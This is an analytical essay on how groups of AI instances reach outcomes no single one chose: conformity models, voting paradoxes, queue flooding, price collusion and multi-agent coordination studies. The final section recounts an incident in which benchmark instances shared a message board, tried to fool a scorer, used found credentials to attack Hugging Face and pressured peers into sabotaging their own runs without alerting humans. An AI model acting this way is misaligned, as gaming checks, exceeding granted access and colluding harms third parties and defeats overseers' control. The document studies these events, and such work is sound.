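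If β is greater than 1 and h is small, they cross three times. Nearly everyone supports A at the highest crossing, and most support B at the lowest. Small disturbances die out at both. The middle crossing is a tipping point, and the group moves away from it in one direction or the other. The lowest crossing is a metastable state, where the group can stay for a long time even though its members' own bias favors A.

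Increasing h shifts the curve to the left. The lower resting point and the tipping point move closer together, merge and then disappear. At the moment they merge, the curve just touches the line, so the two have the same slope. The slope of the line is 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), which equals β(1 − m²) because tanh[β(m + h)] = m at a crossing. Setting this to 1 gives

m = −√(1 − 1/β).

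Rearranging the equation for a crossing gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Substituting the value of m then gives the boundary of the metastable region:

|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, the boundary is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. If h is 0.2, below the boundary, an instance that sees an even split chooses its favoured opinion 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split ends up with about 99% holding that opinion. But if more than about 72% of the group start with the other opinion, the group settles with about 94% holding it. Every instance still follows the same rule, but with so large a majority against its favoured opinion, it chooses that opinion only 6% of the time. If h were 0.3, above the boundary, the group would return to the favoured opinion from any start.

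Stronger conformity allows a group to get stuck despite a much stronger bias:

| Conformity strength (β) | Largest bias (h) that allows a metastable state | How often an instance with that bias picks its favoured opinion at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

At β = 4, an instance that looks almost perfectly reliable when opinion is evenly split could belong to a group that settles on the opposite view.

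The calculation assumes a very large group. In a smaller one, random swings will eventually push the group past the tipping point and back to the favoured side. If each instance replies once per round on average, a standard approximation for β = 2 and h = 0.2 gives an average wait of roughly 75 rounds for 50 instances but more than 20,000 rounds for 200. Near the boundary, group size can determine whether a metastable state ends quickly or outlasts any realistic task.

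De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the opinion pairs were in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B generally conformed less and had fewer such pairs. To check the region's boundary, they chose 20 pairs at random for each model and ran ten simulations of each pair, with 95% of the instances starting on the disfavoured side. For pairs inside the region, the groups tended to stay on that side, and for pairs outside it, they returned to the favoured side. It is less certain exactly which pairs are vulnerable, because rewording the prompt moved some across the boundary.

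A group in the metastable region also retains the effects of past influence. When the experimenters gradually changed the outside pressure on a group and then reversed the change, the group's opinion did not retrace its path. Two groups with the same members and under the same current pressure could hold opposite opinions because earlier pressure had come from different sides. Each instance read the list of current opinions before adding its own, so the earlier pressure still had an effect even though no instance remembered it. A committed minority, whose members never change their opinion, can tip such a group to the other side.

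A metastable opinion resembles a group goal because the group restores it after small disturbances, and because no member favours it when opinion is evenly split. But the group keeps the opinion only if most members already hold it, and does not reach it from varied starting points. The agreement on M in Llama 3.1 groups is a better example, because those groups reached M both from a neutral start and from unanimous agreement on Q.

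### Conformity or a shared bias

Copies of a model can also agree without influencing one another, because they have the same bias. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) separates shared bias from mutual influence in three small open models. Each instance occupied a point on a square grid, saw only the yes-or-no states of its four neighbours, and had to say which state it would like to have. The method compares how an instance's answer changes with its neighbours' states to how often it gives the same answer regardless of them.

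Shared bias accounted for nearly all the agreement. At the lowest temperature, where word choice is least random, Llama 3.1 8B responded most strongly to its neighbours of the three models. By the fitted formula, even an instance whose four neighbours all said "no" would say "yes" about 94% of the time. Phi-4-mini hardly responded to its neighbours.

This is consistent with the results for opinions, where Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the less conformist models. Four neighbours are a much weaker signal than a list of 49, and the question on the grid was so abstract that the model had little reason to depart from a habit of saying "yes". To tell conformity from shared bias, a tester has to vary what an instance sees of the others and measure how its answer changes.

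### Whether stronger models conform more

In all three families where De Marzo and colleagues could compare two sizes, the larger model usually had the higher β, though the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) similarly reports that, in naming games that mixed models from seven families, larger models more strongly repeat whatever the majority of their memory contains, and that the stronger model's convention takes over the group.

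*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found the opposite for questions with a correct answer. Larger and more accurate models conformed less to a unanimous but wrong majority. The relationship was strong when models reasoned before answering (rank correlation of −0.78), but weaker and not statistically significant when they answered immediately. Models also conformed more on harder tasks.

These findings are compatible if conformity depends on what other information an instance has. When two names are equally good, the majority's choice is the only useful information, and a more capable model makes better use of it. When a model can work out the answer to a question, it has a reason to resist the majority. If so, more capable models would conform less on questions they can check, but not on matters of taste, convention or judgment. De Marzo and colleagues tested the latter kind of question with reasoning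 switched off or kept to a minimum, so their results may overstate how much the same models would conform after thinking a question through.

Following others often helps when there is a right answer. *Physics of Agents* (2026) simulated about 10,000 communities of instances over eight rounds of discussion. On objective questions, majorities switched from a wrong answer to the right one more often than from right to wrong. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of instances with groups of people on a card-selection reasoning task. The instances followed their peers more closely than people did, though both gave some weight to their own first answers. Following the majority improved an instance's answer when the majority had a better one and made it worse when the majority had a worse one.

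The effect of group size on conformity is less settled. For the three models that De Marzo and colleagues tested with 20 to 500 instances, β stayed level or rose with group size, while h tended to shrink, so larger groups should be at least as likely to get stuck. However, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini instances conformed at about the same rate, between 55% and 65%, in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Flint and colleagues also cite earlier work in which groups whose members could all see one another's choices failed to agree above a certain size.

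### How far the results reach

Most of the experiments forced an instance to choose between two options. De Marzo and colleagues discarded any reply that matched neither opinion and left the instance's previous opinion in place. An instance couldn't abstain, ask for reasons or propose a compromise, any of which might break up a majority that rests only on numbers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a forced choice also hides how much conformity depends on the distance between answers. All the frontier models tested conformed readily when the majority's answer was close to their own, but hardly at all when it was far away. Five other participants had about as much influence as ten. The fitted rule for P(m) has no term for the distance between the two options, although some of its effect may show up as a larger bias.

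The wording of instructions can also produce the conformity that an experiment is meant to measure. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, 80% of the instances had a private belief that contradicted the group's official position, but their instructions gave them the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in". Their high rate of conformity partly reflects this instruction. De Marzo and colleagues gave their instances no such goal, and the S-shaped rule held across five wordings of their prompt.

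The lack of memory in their experiment is a larger departure from real use. A working instance can read its own earlier reasoning and decisions, which might help it resist a majority or might make a group that has gone wrong even harder to correct. Instances in the naming game do have a short memory. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games with groups of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash instances, each connected to three neighbours. Longer memory made groups slower to settle on well-mixed networks. On clustered networks, it made them settle sooner, but often on several local conventions instead of one.

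A model's conformity is only one of several things that determine whether its instances reach a common preference. Another is the randomness of their output. In a version of the naming game by De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, 2026), groups of Phi-3 14B instances at a temperature near zero still had about seven competing words after 90,000 exchanges, while groups at high temperatures agreed much sooner.

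Many of the models are also old or small. The naming-game studies used models released between 2023 and 2025, or probabilities taken from them, and Passaro and colleagues reused the older probabilities in October 2026. The nine models in the opinion experiments date from 2024 and 2025. The Asch study confirms that more recent frontier models still conform, but it doesn't measure β and h, so it can't show how many of their opinions would fall in the metastable region. Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment is somewhat closer to ordinary work because instances read lyrics before choosing. Early choices still swayed the outcome.

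Supporting an opinion is also different from pursuing a goal. The instances in these experiments only put a word in brackets, and their choice had no further consequences. "Misalignment" has a narrow meaning here as well. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) mentions an opinion-dynamics study that counts an agent as aligned when it follows its own default position, and De Marzo and colleagues use the word in much the same way. A group of instances that prefer cats by default but settle on dogs is misaligned in this sense, although no harm results. If a model's default position were harmful, a group stuck on the opposite position would be an improvement.

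The evidence from longer tasks is still indirect. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also cites a comparison between single agents and organisations of several agents, using models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Conformity might have contributed, but so might the division of work or the pressure of the business goals. An experiment could isolate the effect of conformity by giving a group a long programming task that involves an arbitrary choice, such as between two equivalent libraries. Most of the instances would start with the library that a lone instance rarely picks. If the group kept using it, and rewrote the code whenever someone swapped in the other library, conformity would have produced a preference that the group acts on.

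## How voting rules and separate incentives produce outcomes no instance chose

Conformity changes what the members of a group choose, but a group can also reach an outcome that no member chose when each keeps to its own judgment or task. This can happen because of how the group counts votes, or because each member does what is best for itself and the combined result is bad for everyone.

### A release that every instance rejects

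Suppose a company asks three instances whether to release a new version of a program. A release has to meet three conditions: the tests cover the changes, the program is secure, and engineers can undo the release if something breaks. Each instance finds a different condition unmet.

| | Tested | Secure | Reversible | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Instance 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
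| Instance 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the company asks for overall verdicts, all three instances reject the release. If it has them vote on each condition and releases the program when every condition passes, each condition passes by two votes to one and the program is released. The instances make the same judgments in both cases, and none of them contradicts itself.

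Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, called it the discursive dilemma and showed that it can affect any group that reasons from several premises to a conclusion. In one example, three employees who own a company vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. All three vote against the purchase, although there is a majority for each of the premises that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they could bear the loss of pay.

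The dilemma can be common. Suppose each instance has a 70% chance of finding each condition met, independently. A vote on the conditions then approves the release 48% of the time, while a majority of overall verdicts approves it 27% of the time, so the two methods disagree in 21% of cases. In about 2% of cases, the vote on the conditions releases the program although every instance rejects it. With 101 instances, the methods would disagree almost every time, because each condition would nearly always win a majority while only about a third of the instances found all three met. Copies of one model tend to agree about the same program, so such splits should be rarer among them than this calculation suggests.

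Neither method is always better. If each instance instead has a 70% chance of judging a condition correctly, three instances that vote on the conditions will release a sound program 48% of the time, compared with 27% if they vote on the verdict. But they will also release a program with one unmet condition 13% of the time, compared with 6%. A company that fears a bad release more than a delay should have the instances vote on the verdict.

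### Why a better voting rule doesn't remove the problem

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. They considered methods of combining yes-or-no judgments that work whatever the members think, give every member equal weight, and apply the same rule to every question, using only the members' answers to that question. No such method can guarantee that the group answers every question, avoids contradicting itself, and accepts whatever follows from its answers.

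To prove this for three members, suppose instance 1 finds a program both tested and secure, instance 2 finds it only tested, and instance 3 finds it only secure. Two instances then accept each of the statements "it is tested", "it is secure" and "it is not both". Equal weight and equal treatment require the group to give all three statements the same answer. If the group accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it also contradicts itself, because rejecting "it is not both" means accepting that the program is tested and secure.

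Unless its members happen to hold similar enough views that the problem doesn't arise, a group therefore has to give something up. It can give one member the authority to decide, as when an orchestrator settles disagreements among its subagents. It can settle some questions first and let the answers dictate the rest, as the company does when it votes on the conditions. Or it can require such large majorities that it often reaches no decision.

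The problem also arises when a group decides one question at a time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit which answers make sense. A collective of instances that records its decisions in a shared file would face the same constraint. To stay consistent with its earlier decisions, it might have to adopt a position that most or even all of its members reject.

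In later work, List and Pettit concluded that a group that manages its judgments in this way can be an agent in its own right. Its view on a question still depends on its members, but predicting that view requires knowing what they think about both that question and related ones, and how the group combines their answers.

### Companies as a kind of artificial intelligence

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends this argument by treating organised groups and AI systems as two versions of the same thing. He suggests that a group agent is an AI system that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. For List, an agent has a representation of how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. A company or a court can meet these conditions. Workers on strike usually don't, even though they act together, because their individual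 aims are enough to explain the strike.

List compares groups of people with single AI systems. A collective of instances would combine the two, since its members would be AI systems and their procedures would determine what the group does. The release vote produces a verdict, but to be an agent, the group would also need goals of its own and some way to act on them.

The comparison matters most for responsibility. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. If the program the three instances released did damage, there could be a similar gap in responsibility, because each instance could point to its vote against release. List thinks people are responsible for what an AI system does only to the extent that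 they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems or their legal representatives can answer for the results.

### Whether the verdict belongs to the rule

On a simpler view, the approval comes from the voting rule, and whoever wrote the rule is responsible for the approval. The same instances with the same judgments would have rejected the release if the company had asked each one for an overall verdict. Anyone who knows the rule and the nine judgments about the conditions can work out the result without supposing that the group has a mind.

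*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes a related objection, that List and Pettit's core argument is invalid. A group may have to believe things that few of its members believe, and its belief about one question may depend on what its members think about other questions. It does not follow that facts about the group are irreducible to facts about its members, or that they cannot be predicted from them. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, also rejects List and Pettit's conclusion and traces it to an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention.

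Defenders of group agents draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If two groups whose members hold the same judgments can reach different verdicts, those judgments cannot fully explain either verdict. But the objectors can add the voting rule to the explanation. For the release vote, that seems to be enough, since the company wrote the rule and the instances only supplied answers. This reply would be less convincing if the instances had developed the procedure themselves and kept revising it to fit their past decisions, because no human designer would have chosen the rule and the group would be doing some of what List expects of an agent.

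The result also depends on instances voting honestly, and Moen's objection to group agents gives us reason to doubt that they will. Suppose instance 1 knows how the company counts votes and cares only about stopping the release. It can report that the program is untested, as instance 3 does, and the testing condition then fails by two votes to one. This single false report prevents the release but also leaves the company with a false record of its tests. The company could find out whether instances do this by explaining the counting rule to some groups but not others and comparing their reports on the same program.

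### A queue that everyone floods

Instances can produce an outcome that none of them chose even without a vote. Anthropic asked instances to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The instances had no other way to coordinate, and they soon flooded the system with background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

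A simple model shows why each instance would do this. Suppose ten instances share a queue that picks requests at random. If each sends one request a second, each gets 10% of the places. An instance that switches to 30 a second gets 30 places out of 39, or 77%. Once all ten have switched, each is back to 10% and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. An instance that slowed down alone would get only about 0.4% of the places, so none has a reason to go first. (The 117 accepted jobs may have been all the system had room for, so the figures don't show how much work the flooding prevented.)

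Instances might restrain themselves if they cared how the others fared. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o instances that worked in shared factories and dropped out if they couldn't cover their daily needs. When the experimenters used instructions to remove benevolence from every member, the population quickly collapsed. When they varied the share of members given these instructions, the average population changed abruptly at a share of about 25%. A minority of uncaring members can therefore change the result for the whole group.

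Bad outcomes can also come from similar instances making the same mistake, not only from self-interest. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When they added a warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Apparently each agent expected the others to follow the tip, so nearly all of them avoided the recommended road.

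Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. The average for such a group is 71 minutes, much lower than 95, but the agents bore nearly all of the delay.

### Matching prices without a private channel

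Similar behaviour can benefit the instances at someone else's expense. In a Bertrand game, a standard economic model of price competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller. If all sellers have the same costs, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is barely above cost. Anthropic had between three and eight instances play such a game. Each aimed to maximise its own profit and paid the same wholesale price of 10.

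When the instances had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

Repetition can make a high price worth keeping. Suppose n sellers charge 20 and share 100 customers, so that together they earn 1,000 a round and each earns 1,000/n. A seller that undercuts the rest by a penny earns almost 1,000 once, but then nothing if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. If δ is the chance that another round follows, keeping the price is worth (1,000/n)/(1 − δ) in total. This is at least as good as undercutting when

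δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three sellers can therefore sustain the price if the chance of another round is at least 67%, while eight need at least 87.5%. They can do this without exchanging messages if each can see the others' prices and expects them to react.

Anthropic describes the price matching as collusion, but identical prices are weak evidence of it. Sellers that competed as hard as possible would also end up charging the same price, slightly above 10. How far above 10 the prices stayed is more informative. The explicit agreements in the games with a private channel are much stronger evidence.

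### Separate agents for separate users

Each instance in the pricing game worked for itself, but in practice an instance often works for one of several people who share something scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared serving such people through a single coordinator that handled everyone's requests with giving each person a separate agent that could message the others. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models in each.

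In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers each wanted a change merged before a deadline, but there weren't enough testing machines for all four. In the third, patients with urgent problems called a fully booked clinic, which had to move routine appointments to fit them in. The table shows the average results for two Claude models.

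| Setting | What counts as success | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

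In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared order or booking, and one user made a specific request, such as only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the team did.

Teams with a shared budget often failed because agents did nothing. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% of agents took some action on the jobs, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. In other teams, agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a better total can leave particular users worse off. These counts rely on a Claude model's judgment of whether the other agent had consented, which Paliskara and colleagues did not check against human judgments.

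The token budget and the merge queue both require someone to decide whose work comes last, and an agent that serves one user has little reason to volunteer that user. In the merge queue, teams put the more valuable change first in only 19% to 49% of pairs, while a random order would do so in about half. Coordinators did so in at least 97%. With the token budget, adding a team lead told to rank jobs by value raised the Claude teams' scores, and teams with a lead outperformed the coordinator when there were four or eight users. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once each agent knew the release manager's priorities.

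Rival interests explain less of the gap in the other two settings. Opus 5 agents at the clinic often booked an urgent patient for a later day rather than move a routine appointment. With instructions that included a rule against this, the team's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator without those instructions. Opus 5 teams with no message channel did better than teams with one, though agents in every team could still read shared patient notes.

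In the personal assistant setting, the problem was partly timing. The user's request had almost always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in its context only 47% to 67% of the time when it placed the order. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of these episodes succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it.

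The comparison therefore combines several differences. A coordinator serves everyone, has all the requests in one context, and doesn't have to wait for messages. To isolate the effect of divided loyalty, an experimenter could keep the separate agents and their separate information but tell each one to do what is best for all the users.

### Which outcomes the groups would restore

None of these experiments disturbed a group partway through to see whether the outcome came back, so any classification is provisional. The release vote is the easiest to classify. If the company withdrew the program and held the vote again, the instances would approve it again, but only because their judgments and the rule had stayed the same. Because a fixed feature of the setting would restore the outcome, the outcome is a side effect of the rule. It would become a group goal if the instances acted on their verdict,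 for example by repairing and relaunching a program that each of them had voted against.

The flooded queue is probably a side effect, as is the crowded road, although it looks more like a goal at first. If an engineer shut down half of the background programs, the instances would probably restart them, but each would be trying to recover its own place in the queue. If the engineer instead guaranteed every instance a place, extra requests would gain them nothing, and the flooding should stop for good. The agents on the road gained nothing from the crowding, which depended on one sentence in their instructions.

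*Worse Together* provides some evidence from interventions, although Paliskara and colleagues introduced them only at the start of new runs or reruns. When they supplied a ranking, teams completed more valuable work, and the agents did not restore the old pattern. The poor results with the token budget and merge queue therefore look like side effects. Personal assistants kept overriding one another even when house rules prohibited it, but persistent conflict over an order doesn't show that the agents were defending a common outcome.

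The agreed price floor is the best candidate for a group goal. The sellers had a reason to protect it, and collusion appeared in games with different numbers of sellers. To test this, an experimenter could take control of one seller, cut its price for a few rounds and then raise it again. Sellers that only copy the lowest price would follow it down and might stay there. If the sellers instead punished the cut and then led prices back up, they would be restoring the agreed floor. The experimenter would also need a baseline from an instance acting alone, such as one that sets a price once without seeing its rivals' prices or expecting another round. If that instance undercut the floor, the sellers would be maintaining the high price only as a group.

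## How instances take up a project that nobody assigned

The sellers in the pricing game got their basic aim, profit, from their instructions, but instances can also take up aims from one another. In July 2026, about 700 instances of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them separate tests, meant to keep them from communicating, and had not told them to attack anything.

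Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs it mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which record each instance's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board that the instances used.

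### From impossible tasks to an attack

The instances were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the instance has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, the flaw can't be used this way, which unintentionally makes the task impossible. OpenAI started tens of thousands of instances. About 95% of those in the attack ran an internal research model, and about 5% ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

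Instances had left messages for one another before. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an instance in a training run on 12 May needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another instance might have the file, so it left a note requesting it on a shared server that supplied software. Other instances began finding such notes the next day and wrote their own. In early July, heavy traffic from instances crashed the server. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. A day later, instances were exchanging messages again.

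One instance started the main board that evening after deciding that its task was impossible, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 instances had posted 1,188 messages. Newcomers were often thrilled, and one wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". About ten hours after the first message, an instance arrived that had the same task as the founder, but OpenAI allowed it to do much more work. The founder sent this successor a file of findings, and the successor became the board's main coordinator.

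By then, the instances had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting their flags. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any instance that had not used the specified flaw. An instance that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript. Most of what the instances did next, including the attack, was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

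The mistake gave the instances a common project. Advice about one program helped only the few instances working on it, but a way to fool the scorer would help every instance with an impossible task. By 10 July, most messages were about general methods, such as replacing the target programs with easier ones, changing the instances' own records or interfering with the grading.

Hugging Face came into the project as a possible source of information. On 9 July, the founder noticed a restricted dataset there and asked whether anyone had access. Another instance found working login credentials the next day, and early on 11 July it extracted data from one of the company's servers. A second instance confirmed that the method worked. The share of the board's instances taking part then jumped from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the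 attack. About 1,200 instances used the board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

Of 533 instances that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, although some may have done so only briefly. This doesn't mean that 90% of all instances would have joined, because fewer than one in ten of the instances that OpenAI started ever used the board. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an instance was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

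The attack seems to have produced nothing that helped against the scorer. Early on 12 July, many instances stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysts had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody knows why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining instances on 13 July.

### What the attackers were after

Wijk and colleagues took the transcripts of 100 instances that joined during the busiest hour and had AI analysts classify the reasons for joining that appeared in them. An instance could have several reasons.

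| Reason for joining | Instances out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another instance | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The analysts judged that the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the instances, and solutions or records of other runs for about 30. The two reasons are hard to separate, because the record of an earlier run might also show how the scorer worked.

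Nearly every instance therefore had a reason connected with passing its own test, while only about a fifth mentioned helping others. But the board could also influence an instance that had no wish to help. One recognised that the attack went beyond its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It used its peers' behaviour as a justification, which is closer to conformity than to altruism. Many other instances also recognised this, but it rarely changed what they did, and although one refused to take part, none alerted a human.

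These figures may contain errors. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These analysts missed data, reported differences between datasets that did not exist, and often adopted the viewpoint of the instance they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the analysts lied, and they warn that the analysts may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. They also had no time to check the table of reasons in detail. Still, it would take many errors to close the gap between 97 and 21. A harder problem is that an instance's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

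### Instances that risked their own tasks

In what Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments, an instance endangered its own task to gain information for the others. An instance trying only to pass its own test would have had no reason to do this. Some information was almost impossible to get any other way, because the scorer ran only after an instance had submitted its answer, and submitting ended the run. An instance could arrange for details of its grading to reach the board, but it could not use them itself.

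Other volunteers tried to shut down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If no easier version did, the volunteer would almost certainly fail. A third group experimented on the systems that carried out their own commands, and some of them crashed. During one such experiment, seven instances stopped within five minutes, the most in any five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment caused the stoppages.

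The successor often appointed a long-running instance as a recruiter. Recruiters looked for instances that had nearly used up their budgets and urged them, sometimes forcefully, to volunteer. One instance, KAM1196A, had promised to shut down its target program, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to postpone the experiment for two hours. Another instance replied that KAM1196A was poisoned and so had nothing to lose, while the result would save hundreds. It asked KAM1196A to honour its commitment. KAM1196A noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness and the value to others mattered more. The investigators are not certain that it went through with the experiment.

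An instance could give in to this pressure even with plenty of budget left. One with a very large budget worried that it would forfeit its own chance, until others persuaded it. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." Another instance, which had first proposed collecting information about the scorer in this way, prepared its own experiment. It then estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of ruining its task, for very little benefit, and removed it minutes before submitting.

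The recruiters' argument follows the same rule as team rewards, wb > c, except that w is now how much a volunteer cares about the others' results. Suppose an experiment would raise the chances of 300 instances by one percentage point each, so the benefit b is three tasks. A volunteer with a 2% chance of passing gives up 0.02 of a task (c), and should agree if w is above 0.02/3, or about 0.007. A volunteer with a 60% chance should agree only if w is above 0.2. Because recruiters chose instances with poor prospects and reminded them of those prospects, the volunteers needed to care only slightly about the others. Most of these sacrifices are therefore evidence of a little altruism, or of obedience, but not of strong devotion to the group.

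The volunteers probably gave up much more than they thought. No scorer read the transcripts, so a poisoned instance could still have passed by submitting its flag. A volunteer lost that chance when it crashed its own run to investigate a check that didn't exist.

In these experiments, one volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen others, managed to send back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Later instances used this to design more precise experiments. A lone instance could not have done the same, however large its budget, because it would have had nobody to report to. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of instances free-riding by leaving the general work to others and concentrating on their own tasks. Instances rarely traded favours explicitly.

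### Coordinators, and how the attack spread

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the board as a "sprawling hierarchy". A bee swarm has no such hierarchy, since a scout can advertise a site but cannot assign jobs to particular bees. The successor sent hundreds of assignments, and its share of all assignments on the board fell from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Instances often passed on parts of the assignments they received. Of 30 instances chosen at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor. The instances also developed holds and vetoes to manage what they shared.

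Baronchelli, who wrote before the investigators published their findings, argued that the instances did not need a commander with a complete picture of the operation, because the board made each instance's discoveries available to the others. The attack largely supports this view. The successor was not one of the attack's main coordinators, and only 25 of the 100 joiners cited an assignment. JAN183411, an instance that did much to direct the attack, took on that role after making a technical breakthrough of its own.

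The attack spread much as support for a nest site does among bees. One member made a discovery, another confirmed it, and the rest soon followed. But a bee that follows a dance checks whether the site would make a good home, whereas the instances checked only that their method of attack worked. They were guessing that Hugging Face held something useful about the scorer, and many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The simulated scouts that danced without inspecting sites also agreed firmly, but on an arbitrary site. The instances' agreement is similarly weak evidence that Hugging Face was a sensible target, even for their own purposes.

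### Whose goal it was

Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, regards the incident as the work of a collective and writes in *Import AI 471* that cooperation allowed the instances to "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". The project to find a general way to fool the scorer fits the behavioural definition of a group goal fairly well. The instances pursued it by several routes and kept it going when members dropped out. The founder passed on its findings when its own budget was running low. In another case, the instance responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced that it would replace the file, waited for objections and then did so.

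However, there is no baseline for how an instance would behave alone. Most of the instances were looking for a way to cheat before they found the board, so a lone instance with an impossible task would probably also have tried to fool the scorer. It might even have tried to get into Hugging Face without the board. In May, an instance in a training run had already used someone else's exposed credentials to search the site for a file.

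OpenAI accidentally ran something like a disturbance test when it replaced the server. The messages disappeared, and instances soon built a new board. Those instances had started after the old board was gone, so they could not have been continuing its work from memory, even though the result looks like restoration. Each may have had its own tendency to look for help when stuck. Training may also have strengthened that tendency, because OpenAI trained the research model while the earlier board was in use. If instances that read the notes completed more tasks, training would have reinforced looking for notes along with whatever else helped.

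What a group leaves behind can also affect later instances. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, instances in a separate test found keys that the attackers had left in shared storage and used them to gain administrator access inside OpenAI. These instances had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they may have used the keys for purposes of their own.

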